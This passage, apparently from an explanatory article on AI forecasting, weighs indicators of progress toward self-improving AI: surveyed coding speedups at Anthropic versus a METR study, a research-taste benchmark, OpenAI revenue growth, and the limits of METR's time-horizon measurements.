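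Uplift is closer to what the feedback-loop scenarios are about, but it is hard to measure. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast, and seven months later, 4 times as fast. They suspect that staff overestimate. They also cited a METR study that found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR believes is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The world would be on very different branches depending on which source is right.

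A newer test, described in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), measures research taste. P-Zero Research gave AI systems eight tasks from real AI development and compared them with 24 human experts. AI's score had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost. The result partly persuaded Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that self-improving AI was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. The test covers designing experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing which problems to study.

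Revenue is the easiest sign to observe. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, so reaching nearly $70 billion by September would multiply it by about three and a half in nine months. That is close to Kokotajlo's fourfold mark, with a quarter of the year left. But revenue also rises when more people buy the same AI, so it could grow quickly even if capability stalled. A scenario writer could treat revenue as evidence about adoption and use the other measures for capability.

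The OECD used time horizon to separate its branches, but METR's current test can't measure horizons long enough to tell the three faster branches apart. All three pass 16 hours by 2030, and METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's May 2026 reading for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", which is enough to rule out the four-hour stall.

METR's tests also become much more expensive to build as the tasks get longer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have "basically given up" measuring time horizons by 2027. If that happened, nobody could tell whether time horizons were still doubling at a steady rate or doubling faster and faster.
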